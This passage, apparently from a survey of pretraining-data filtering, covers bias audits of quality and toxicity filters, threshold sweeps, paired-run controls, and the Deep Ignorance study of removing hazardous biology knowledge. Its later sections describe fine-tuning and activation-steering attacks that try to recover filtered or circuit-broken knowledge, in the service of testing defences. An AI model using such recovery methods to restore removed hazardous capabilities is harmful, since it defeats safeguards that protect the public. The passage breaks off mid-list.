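They treat this as a vulnerability, and someone who wants to slip text into a training corpus could exploit it. But some changes of verdict are justified, because a rewrite can remove advertisements and put a muddled page in order, and rating instructions often reward those improvements. Ostapenko and colleagues' medical prompt, for example, gives fewer points to disorganised text. To separate bias from real improvement, people would have to rate both versions of each page.

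Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 documents by the language model's criteria, and the students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average than the model's. This suggests the model's scores were too high. But the researchers chose documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller.

Human ratings can't establish which filter is best for training. As described earlier, the filter that agreed best with Li and colleagues' annotators did not produce the best model. Disagreement among the annotators doesn't seem to be the reason, because even on the 281 documents they labeled unanimously, a filter's agreement with them had no clear relationship to model performance. Models trained on data from filters that agreed more with the annotators tended to do slightly better on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step questions,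 and slightly worse on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

### Auditing removals by group

If a filter deletes most of the text in a dialect that no benchmark tests, the average benchmark score may not change. Auditors therefore also compare removal rates across groups of documents.

The best-known early audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined C4, a corpus made from one 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. C4's makers had discarded every document that contained any word on a list of obscene terms. The audit compared C4 with a version made without this filter and found that the filter disproportionately removed documents in African American English and documents about LGBTQ+ identities, among others.

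The list also tended to remove longer documents. It cut C4 from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, a loss of about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it kept. Classifiers that remove a whole document for one high-scoring chunk have the same length effect.

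An audit of a filter needs the corpus from both before and after filtering. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51% of the pages in C4 came from servers in the United States, and that Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Those figures describe only the filtered corpus, so we can't tell from them how much of the imbalance came from the filters and how much from the crawl.

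In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues applied a copy of GPT-3's quality filter to American high-school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) also warns that quality classifiers may remove good text written in dialects or colloquial language.

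Each of these audits covered one filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven, using five samples of about 103,000 English documents from a 2024 crawl. They found people's names in the text, looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
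|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as reference | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

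Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that toxicity filters make women's under-representation worse. The direction is clear for most of these filters, but the effect is small. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions in the unfiltered samples and 21.2% after the C4 word list, which has the highest removal rates of the five toxicity filters. The OpenWebText quality classifier raises their share to 24.7%. An audit should therefore report how the makeup of the corpus changes as well as the ratio of the removal rates. (The toxicity filters in this test removed single sentences. The original C4 filter removed whole documents, so its effect could be larger.)

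Some of the gap also comes from removals that many developers would want. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, but it was not among the five most common for Western women in the full samples. Wikidata mostly covers well-known people, so the audit concerns writing about public figures. It can't measure how the filters treat writing by members of each group, which Gururangan and colleagues studied.

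A low average quality score for a source does not establish that filtering will hurt the model on that source's subject. Longpre and colleagues applied the quality classifier used for Google's PaLM model to the Pile, a corpus with labelled sources. Wikipedia scored highest, while medical papers, academic text and code scored low. Yet when they filtered C4 with the same classifier and trained models on the result, the lightest filter raised scores on biomedical questions by 6.1% and on academic questions by 6.4%, the largest gains of any subject. Scores on questions about books fell by 2.2%. The two findings come from different corpora, however, and a web page about medicine may score quite differently from a medical paper.

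A high removal rate does not prove that the removals are wrong. In this invented audit, people read a sample of the removed documents from each group.

| Group | Removal rate | Removed documents judged good | Share of the group wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sites | 4% | 25% | 1% |
| Forums in a regional dialect | 12% | 75% | 9% |
| Online shops | 12% | 8% | 1% |

The filter removes the same share of the forums and the shops, but most of what it removes from the shops is junk. The auditor can see this difference only by reading the samples. The readers of the forum posts should know the dialect, since an outsider may mistake its grammar for errors. The auditor should also compare groups within the same source and topic where possible. Otherwise a filter that removes forum posts of every kind will appear biased against whichever dialects are common on forums. The estimates need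 the same intervals as those from any other sample of removed documents.

Outsiders can rarely run such an audit. Dodge and colleagues could run one because they hosted versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and listed ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports do not mention filtering harmful text.

### Choosing a threshold by training

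When there is no clear threshold for good text, a developer can train a model with each of several cut-offs and compare the results. Ostapenko and colleagues did this with their medical classifier. They took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model and continued training it on a mixture of 10% filtered medical text and 90% ordinary pretraining text. They tried cut-offs from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and 2.5 gave the best results. About 28% of the documents in their source, which had already been filtered for educational value, scored above 2.5.

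They also tried using only the highest-scoring documents. The resulting model did worse than one that continued training on the ordinary mixture with no extra medical text. They suspect that the top documents were too alike. The starting model already predicted these documents unusually well, so it may have had little left to learn from them.

Other sweeps have led to very different settings.

| Study | Share discarded, settings tried | Share discarded, best setting |
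|---|---|---|
| Gao | 41–93% | Intermediate, varying by task |
| Longpre and colleagues | 9–54% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues | 80–90% | 90% |
| Ostapenko and colleagues | Cut-offs from 2 to 5 | About 72% |

These studies used different classifiers, corpora and tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The strictest setting in Li and colleagues' sweep performed best, so an even stricter one might have done better. The only safe conclusion is that a cut-off from one project shouldn't be copied into another. Ostapenko and colleagues did reuse their medical cut-off for mathematics without repeating the sweep, and only 10% of the mathematics documents scored above 2.5.

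The length of the training runs can also change which data performs best. In the same study, text rephrased by a language model gave better results than filtered text in short runs but worse results in longer ones, apparently because the rephrased text was less varied. A very strict filter also leaves less varied text, so its results might also look better in short runs than in long ones. A sweep based on short runs could then lead to a cut-off that is too high for the full run, which would be in line with Mohri and colleagues' finding that lighter filtering works better with large training budgets.

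### What removing toxic text costs

Removing toxic text should make a model less likely to produce it, but may also make the model worse at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues tested both effects with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on C4. They removed documents whose Perspective toxicity score was above a threshold, and tried five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. The table shows the average change on question-answering tests, most of which are unrelated to toxicity.

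| Documents removed | Training data left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

Models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. The researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of offensive language before testing identification, so this extra training did not fully make up for what the filter had removed. The model trained with the inverse filter did best on every identification test.

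Longpre and colleagues caution that question-answering performance may have dropped simply because there was less data. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because a quality filter that left 73% of the data raised the average by 1.2%, and the inverse toxicity filter also removed text without lowering the average. But neither comparison is a proper control, since a quality filter removes junk that a model can easily do without. The proper control, a model trained after removing the same amount of text at random, is missing.

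Perspective selected the documents to remove and also scored much of the text that the models produced, so the test of toxic output partly measures whether the models avoid what Perspective flags. The identification tests used separate datasets, so the evidence that filtering worsens identification is somewhat more independent than the evidence that it reduces toxic output.

Removing whole sources gave a similar trade-off. Leaving books, about 7% of the data, out of the Pile lowered the measures of toxic output by 6.2% and identification by 1.3%. Books scored high on both quality and toxicity, because well-edited novels contain plenty of swearing and sex.

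This overlap helps to explain why quality filters don't work as toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier's Wikipedia-based classifier removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the toxicity filters had flagged. The OpenWebText-based one removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. Both therefore increased the share of flagged text in the corpus, the second by about a quarter. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, quality filtering made models better at identifying toxic text and more likely to produce it, which fits this pattern. However, removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output, so the share of toxic text can't be the only cause.

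These results come from small 2023 models tested without the safety training that chat models now receive. They may not hold for a large model that later learns to refuse abusive requests. The lightest filter in the table also did not reduce question-answering performance, so the results are mainly evidence against aggressive filtering. A developer whose model will moderate comments should still keep toxicity identification among the evaluations, and compare the filtered model with one trained on data from which the same amount of text was removed at random.

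## Training paired models to measure a filter's effect

The toxicity experiments lacked one of several controls that paired runs need, a model trained after random removal of text. Paired runs isolate the filter's effect only if nothing else differs between the two models, but filtering always reduces the amount of text as well.

### Designing the runs

The models should have the same architecture, train on the same number of tokens and follow the same schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Developers usually lower this rate during the run. If a filter removes 8% of the text and the run stops 8% early, the model gets less training and finishes at a higher learning rate, either of which could lower its scores.

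To keep the token count equal, the developer has to fill the gap by repeating some of the remaining text or adding new text. Repetition can harm a model, and new text can teach it things the unfiltered model never saw. The developer therefore needs to train a third model after removing the same number of tokens at random and filling the gap in the same way.

| Model | Hazardous questions | School biology | Other subjects |
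|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 50% | 45% |
| 8% of tokens removed at random | 42% | 49% | 44% |
| 8% of tokens removed by the filter | 35% | 46% | 44% |

The filtered model scores one point lower than the unfiltered model on other subjects. The random-removal model also scores one point lower, so this loss doesn't come from the filter's choice of documents. That choice accounts for three points of the loss in biology and seven points of the loss on the hazardous questions. A stricter control would test whether the filter does better than removing scientific papers at random.

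Two models trained on identical data also differ, because training starts from random parameters and takes the documents in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained one-billion-parameter models with three seeds on each of 25 corpora. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds reached 2 points for some corpora. At that level, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points (2 × √2), so a five-point gap could be due to chance. Averaging three runs per corpus would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 1.6 points.

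The unfiltered model has to do well on the target evaluation, or the filter has no room to lower the score. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their unfiltered model until it scored 50% on the public WMDP biology questions, and gave it extra scientific text towards the end of training. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for medical exam questions to give any signal.

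The evaluations of retained knowledge should include the harmless field closest to the filter's target, because wrong removals do the most damage there. Rathi and Radford tested biology alongside their medical target. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately from 53 other subjects. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these subjects overlap with the hazardous questions. That choice is reasonable, but these tests therefore can't measure how much harmless virology the model lost.

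Random removal and repeated seeds are the controls that studies most often omit, mainly because each requires more training runs. One run by O'Brien and colleagues took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and a $476,000 contract covered all their pretraining runs. They released a model for each combination of filters but none trained after random removal.

### The Deep Ignorance scores

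O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the final 50 billion were half web text and half a mix of instructions, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and similar material. They filtered the data in each stage with either the blocklist alone or the blocklist followed by the classifier at its cautious threshold.

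The table shows accuracy on two versions of the hazardous-knowledge test. Guessing would score 25% on either one. MMLU is the broad multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The general average also includes two tests of everyday reasoning.

| Main pretraining | Final stage | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, open completion | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
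|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

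Every filter clearly reduced hazardous knowledge. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, removing 35% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Completion accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points, to roughly chance. Although there was only one unfiltered run, four filtered models all scored well below it on both tests, so random seed variation is unlikely to explain the drop.

The differences between filters are too small to interpret. With 868 multiple-choice questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling alone, and the four filtered models score within 2.8 points of one another. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the blocklist alone reduces both hazardous knowledge and general ability slightly more. That may be true, but establishing it would require repeated runs.

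The general scores need the same caution. One filtered model beats the unfiltered model by 7 points on LAMBADA, but there is no obvious reason why removing virology papers would help a model predict the last word of a passage. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues report a LAMBADA score of 51.9% for the unfiltered model instead of 47.1%, while the filtered model's score is almost unchanged. With the scores from that experiment, the filtered model's lead in the general average shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5. The evidence supports their claim that filtering did no obvious general damage, but it doesn't show that filtering helped.

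### Replacement documents and repetition

All the filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass through their data to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion tokens. If the removed documents were of average length, making up for the missing 8.4% of the corpus meant using about 9% of the remaining documents twice. Repeating so small a share once probably has little effect, since the repetition experiments described earlier found the worst damage when data was repeated far more often.

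The replacement documents are a more serious confounder. In the two models where the classifier reviewed the final stage, the replacements were documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, so those models saw extra text about harmless biology and related subjects. They lost 0.1 and 1.0 points on MMLU, while the two models with only the blocklist in the final stage each lost about 1.7. The losses may have been smaller because the classifier kept good documents that the blocklist would have removed or because the replacements made up for the loss, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

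Any hazardous text among the replacement documents would have raised the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, so the filter may work slightly better than the table suggests. Extra science in those documents would also have raised the models' scores on harmless biology, so the table may understate the damage there. Training an unfiltered model with the same replacement documents swapped in for randomly chosen ones would have shown how large both effects were.

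### Checking the hazardous-knowledge test

A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. On the full WMDP biology test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues gave three large language models the answer options without the questions, and the models chose correctly 50–55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed at random. The researchers dropped these 405 questions from their main test, and the multiple-choice scores above come from the remaining 868.

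| Questions | Unfiltered | Blocklist in both stages | Blocklist, with classifier added in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 answerable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

(Scores for the same model differ slightly between the paper's tables.)

The blocklist alone looks better than the other filter on the full test but slightly worse without the shortcut questions, though neither gap is large enough to trust.

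The blocklist lowered accuracy on the 405 questions by 24 points. These questions evidently measured some knowledge too, because removing biology papers should hardly have affected a model's use of elimination tricks. A model that knows biology can often pick the one true statement out of four without seeing the question. Dropping these questions was still sensible, because their scores mix knowledge with test-taking skill, but it discarded some evidence of the filter's effect.

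The open-completion test removes the options from the prompt, so the model can't compare them and most elimination tricks fail. For each question, the researchers computed the model's probability for each of the four answers separately, corrected for length, and took the most probable as its choice. They first excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, which left 1,076.

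Chance-level scores on the completion test are limited evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because the test is hard even for models that have it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on the full multiple-choice test but only 46% on completion. The filtered models also stayed about 10 points above chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions. They may have kept some knowledge that shows only when the right answer is among the options, or they may be using shortcuts that the three large models missed.

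A filtered model could also score badly because its training data contained fewer exam-style questions, since the blocklist also catches biology quizzes. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained two finished models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents that had been screened with the blocklist.

| Model | Hazardous questions before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.6% | 45.6% |
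| Filtered | 33.9% | 35.8% |

Both models gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed just under 10. Lack of practice with the format does not explain the filter's effect. Both models had probably had enough practice already, since the final training stage included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instructions and exam-style tasks.

### Absent or hidden knowledge

A low score can also mean that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Many safeguards added after pretraining leave the knowledge in the model, and a short period of further training (fine-tuning) brings it back. Fine-tuning is therefore a useful test of whether a filter kept the model from learning the material. Hidden knowledge should return quickly, whereas a model that never learned the material has to learn it for the first time.

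O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP collection of target papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. By their count, earlier studies of comparable attacks had used at most 3,000 steps. Two runs updated all the parameters, and two trained only a small add-on. The filtered models resisted retraining far longer than models with only circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activations on hazardous text.

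Fine-tuning on target papers also teaches the target material, so a rising score doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. The other experiment avoids this problem by fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which should teach almost no hazardous biology. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, so it must still have been present before fine-tuning. The filtered models' scores did not change.

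One attack, which adjusted the model's internal activations until the model answered 32 practice questions correctly, gave a less clear result. On other questions, it raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but not their completion scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. That explanation fits their other results and is a good reason to use both formats.

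Rathi and Radford ran a similar test with medicine, measuring how much fine-tuning a model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model does. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's representations of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with whole medical documents filtered out needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered one. A model trained with individual medical tokens filtered out needed 13 times as many. The RMU model had performed by far the worst on medicine before fine-tuning, but most of that deficit disappeared within a few steps. A developer who tested the models only before fine-tuning would have ranked the methods in the wrong order.

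Retraining can still be practical when a model resists 10,000 steps of it, since each of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They argue that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good hazardous text, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time to collect. That is plausible, but no one has measured how good the text would need to be.

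Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of target papers, and asked each one with and without the abstract. With the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore still help with hazardous questions. The result is also further evidence that the filter removed knowledge specifically, because the filtered models could still read technical biology and answer questions about it. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

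These results may not extend to filters for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues ran similar attacks on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that specific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a willingness to be rude or to comply with a harmful request needs no special knowledge. One pair of small models is weak evidence, but it gives developers reason to doubt that filtering out toxic text will have as lasting an effect as filtering out virology.

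### Token filtering, document filtering and scale

Rathi and Radford used paired runs to compare filtering out whole medical documents with filtering out individual medical tokens. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. In one version of token filtering, called masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces each one in the text.

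The thresholds tested at 521 million parameters filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given rise in medical loss (the model's average error in predicting medical text), token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did. A document filter discards the harmless parts of every document it flags and leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

To compare filters across model sizes, they converted the rise in loss into an effective compute slowdown. Let C be the compute used to train the filtered model, and let C_match be the compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same medical loss. Then:

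slowdown = C / C_match

A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

The figure of 7,000 is much less certain than the figure of 30. Rathi and Radford increase training tokens in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the size, and their largest model used about 890 times as much compute as their smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to an unfiltered model well below the smallest they trained, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the trend. Measuring by loss also favours token filtering somewhat, because the method directly prevents a model from learning to predict medical words. They acknowledge this for masking.

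Their exam results are a fairer comparison. On two sets of medical exam questions, all the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance. Token filtering lowered scores further than document filtering on one of these sets and on the medical part of MMLU. It also slightly lowered scores in biology, the nearest harmless field, but not in other subjects. The advantage of token filtering seems real, but much smaller than the ratio of 7,000 to 30 suggests.

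The slowdown also grew with model size for both kinds of filter, so a small pilot can badly underestimate a filter's effect on a larger model. As compute increased, medical loss fell more slowly for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. To illustrate with invented exponents, suppose the two start with equal loss in a very small run, and that loss then falls in proportion to C^−0.05 without filtering and C^−0.03 with it, where C is compute as a multiple of that small run. An unfiltered model then needs only C_match = C^0.6 to match the filtered model's loss, so the slowdown is C/C_match = C^0.4. This is about 2.5 with ten times the compute and 16 with a thousand times.

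Pilots can also mislead if they apply the filter only late in training, as a developer might do to save money. In Rathi and Radford's runs, filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training. Testing a new filter by continuing to train an existing unfiltered model would therefore understate the effect of filtering from the start.

They also tested whether better classifiers make better filters. They set each classifier's threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens, because otherwise a classifier could have looked better simply by removing more text. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Classifiers that agreed better with the labels generally reduced medical ability more for the same loss of other abilities. Label scores therefore predicted the effect on the model here, unlike in several of the quality-filter studies.

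### When small runs predict large ones

The broadest evidence comes from tests of filters and other data choices meant to improve general ability. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on their 25 corpora. Several of the corpora differed only in the quality filter or in how much text it kept. Comparing 150-million-parameter models, which takes about 2% of the compute, correctly picked the better of two corpora for the billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better than this comparison at one size.

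The 80% is an average over 300 pairs of corpora, and guessing would be right half the time. In some pairs the corpora are very different, such as an old, lightly filtered crawl and a modern, strictly filtered one. Developers more often have to choose between the top 10% and top 20% of pages from a single filter, which is probably harder.

How well small runs predict the results of larger ones also depends a lot on the benchmark. Small runs predicted results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were barely better than guessing until the researchers used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models. Predictions often improved when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that a model gives to the right answer, which can rise long before the model starts choosing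 that answer. Developers testing a hazard filter could use the same measure when their pilot models are too weak to beat chance.

The basic paired design requires identical settings for every run, but this can bias the comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on a standard web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The standard corpus gave better loss and benchmark results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate.

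They explain this with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on test text by approximately:

change = −η × (alignment) + (η² / 2) × (curvature)

Alignment measures how far a step that improves predictions of the training text also improves predictions of the test text. Curvature measures how quickly that benefit fades as the step gets longer. Suppose corpus A has an alignment of 1 and a curvature of 8, while corpus B has 0.8 and 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so B does. (These numbers are invented too.)

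A developer who trains a large model will tune the learning rate to the chosen corpus, so a pilot should predict how each corpus performs after tuning. Wang and colleagues approximate this with less compute by training the pilots at a very low learning rate, where the first-order term dominates the change in loss. They tested the method on 23 versions of training data, including different quality filters and deduplication settings. At a rate thirty times lower than usual, the small model's ranking of these versions had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned billion-parameter models.

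The corpora were ranked by loss on general text, so the method may not work for a specific hazardous ability. Shifts in the best learning rate are also probably a smaller problem for hazard filters, because removing 5% of a corpus should hardly change that rate, whereas keeping only the top 10% of pages could change it considerably.

None of these experiments shows how far the predictions extend, because the largest models in both studies had about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes to training data usually affected small and large models in similar ways, but that models about 370 times smaller than the target predicted it poorly. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that a controlled small experiment measures a real effect at its own size, but that without larger runs,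 no number of small experiments can establish that the effect carries over to a larger size.

For a hazard filter, it is reasonable to train pairs of models at three or four sizes, check whether the filter's effect grows or shrinks with size, and then confirm the trend with one larger pair. Quality filters need more caution because the Common Crawl experiments described earlier suggest that very large training budgets can favour lighter filtering. A small pilot could therefore lead developers to choose the wrong filter, rather than only misjudge the size of its effect.

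### What developers disclose

Companies that train large models could supply much of the missing evidence if they described their filters. Casper and colleagues checked whether the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families, released in 2025 by ten different organisations, mentioned selecting training data for safety.

| Length of description | Model families |
|---|---|
| Dedicated section | Granite 3.3 |
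| About a paragraph | gpt-oss, Nemotron Nano, Phi-4 |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3, Gemma 3 |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA 8B, GLM-4.5 |

Documentation for six of the ten models mentions data filtering, but the table records only the length of each description. Some of the descriptions concern later stages of training, not the pretraining corpus. Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have filtered their data without mentioning it. They chose the models using download figures from October 2025, so documentation for newer models may be better or worse.

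O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several leading developers had said about filtering harmful text from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what or how much they removed, how they found it, or how they judged whether the filter worked.

Without such details, it is hard to learn from failures. Casper and colleagues cite a report that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, although O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers had reduced hazardous knowledge by filtering. The filter's recall, the stage of training at which it was applied, or the size of the model could explain the difference. Model cards often omit even the amount of text removed, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

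## How many missed documents a model can learn from

In the earlier example of a corpus with 400 million documents, a filter with 98% recall misses 8,000 target documents. At the same recall, it would miss 80,000 in a corpus ten times as large. No fixed recall is enough, because what a model learns depends on how many target documents it trains on rather than the percentage the filter caught. It also depends on what those documents contain, how large the model is and how often each document is repeated in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a corpus that repeats some documents two to seven times because of their quality. If a quality classifier gave all 8,000 missed documents high scores, they would supply 16,000 to 56,000 training examples.

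A model can learn something from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and that researchers could still get basic French from it. A filter that classified whole documents by language would have correctly labelled those documents English.

### Adding errors on purpose

Rathi and Radford measured the cost of filtering errors by adding more of them. They took their best token classifier, which already disagreed with the sparse-feature labels on 11% of tokens, and reversed each of its decisions with a fixed probability r. If a is the classifier's original accuracy, the new error rate is:

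error = (1 − a)(1 − r) + a × r

The first term is the share of decisions that were already wrong and stay wrong, and the second is the share of correct decisions that the reversal makes wrong. With an accuracy of 0.89, reversing 5% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and reversing 20% raises it to about 27%.

They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on text filtered with each noisy version. The compute slowdown that filtering caused on medical text fell roughly as a power of the error rate, so each doubling of the error rate divided the slowdown by about the same factor. The first few points of added error therefore do the most damage. Going from 11% to 22% cuts the slowdown by about the same proportion as going from 22% to 44%, which is twice as large an increase.

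The experiment can't show what happens below 11%, the range a developer would most like to know about. It also combines misses and false positives. If 15% of tokens are medical, most of the reversals fall on the other 85% and remove harmless text. The misses it creates are single tokens scattered through filtered passages, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss a whole paragraph.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) measures the effects of misses and false positives separately, though in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Its method is meant to confine an unwanted behaviour to prompts that ask for it, and a "leakage" score measures how far the behaviour spreads to other prompts. At the highest error rate tested, misses raised leakage by 43 points for dangerous medical advice, while false positives lowered it by 9. With both errors at that rate, leakage rose by 25 points, so the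 false positives offset less than half of the increase from misses.

### Filtering more strictly

A developer with a poor classifier can catch more of the target class by lowering the threshold, but this also produces many more false positives. Suppose 10% of a corpus is medical. A moderate threshold removes 80% of the medical tokens and 5% of the others, while a very low one removes 98% of the medical tokens and half of the others. The medical share of the remaining text is 2.3% in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

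Rathi and Radford argue that a sufficiently large model can still learn the other subjects from the text left after filtering. They trained models at several filtering thresholds, again up to 521 million parameters. They found that stricter filtering made the models worse at everything, but gave a better trade-off between medical and other abilities as the models grew.

They present this as a way to get good filtering from a bad classifier, but they ran the threshold experiment with their best one. A bad classifier might have to remove far more text to have the same effect. If it gives its lowest scores to some part of the target class, such as medical advice written in slang, no practical threshold will remove that text.

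The argument about large models also applies to the documents a filter misses. A model that can learn biology from half of the biology text may be able to learn medicine from the small amount of medical text left after filtering. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and suggest that filtering could become less effective again at scales beyond those they tested.

### Learning from weak labels

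Errors can also enter earlier, through the labels used to train the classifier. To simulate this, Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on top of a very small language model and used them to label fresh text. They then used those labels to train a classifier on top of a much larger language model, and tested it against the original labels.

The stronger classifier was more accurate on tokens than the weak classifier whose labels it was trained on, but consistently less accurate on whole documents. This may be because the full training set had 8.2 million tokens but only 128,000 documents, so random mistakes would average out more easily in the token labels. The original token labels also came from sparse features, while the document labels came from a language model, which could also have affected the results.

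The token result is encouraging for developers who can't get good labels. However, the classifiers were weak because they were small and were trained on little data. If the labels had left out every Chinese document, a larger classifier would have had no examples to correct the omission.

Small differences in label quality may also matter more in larger models. Rathi and Radford filtered corpora with token classifiers trained on token, sentence or document labels. Models trained on the filtered corpora were only slightly worse when the classifier had used sentence or document labels instead of token labels, but the gap widened with model size.

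### Misses in a bilingual corpus

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, controlled the misses exactly by using a target they could label perfectly. They had a language model translate simple English stories into Spanish, then tried to train a model that knew English but not Spanish. The largest model had 64 million parameters, and the two languages together came to 1.2 billion tokens. The researchers treated some of the Spanish text as unrecognised and varied that share from 0 to 100%.

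They compared filtering with Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which keeps the target text in the corpus but tries to store what the model learns from it in a removable part of the network:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the target. In this test it was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
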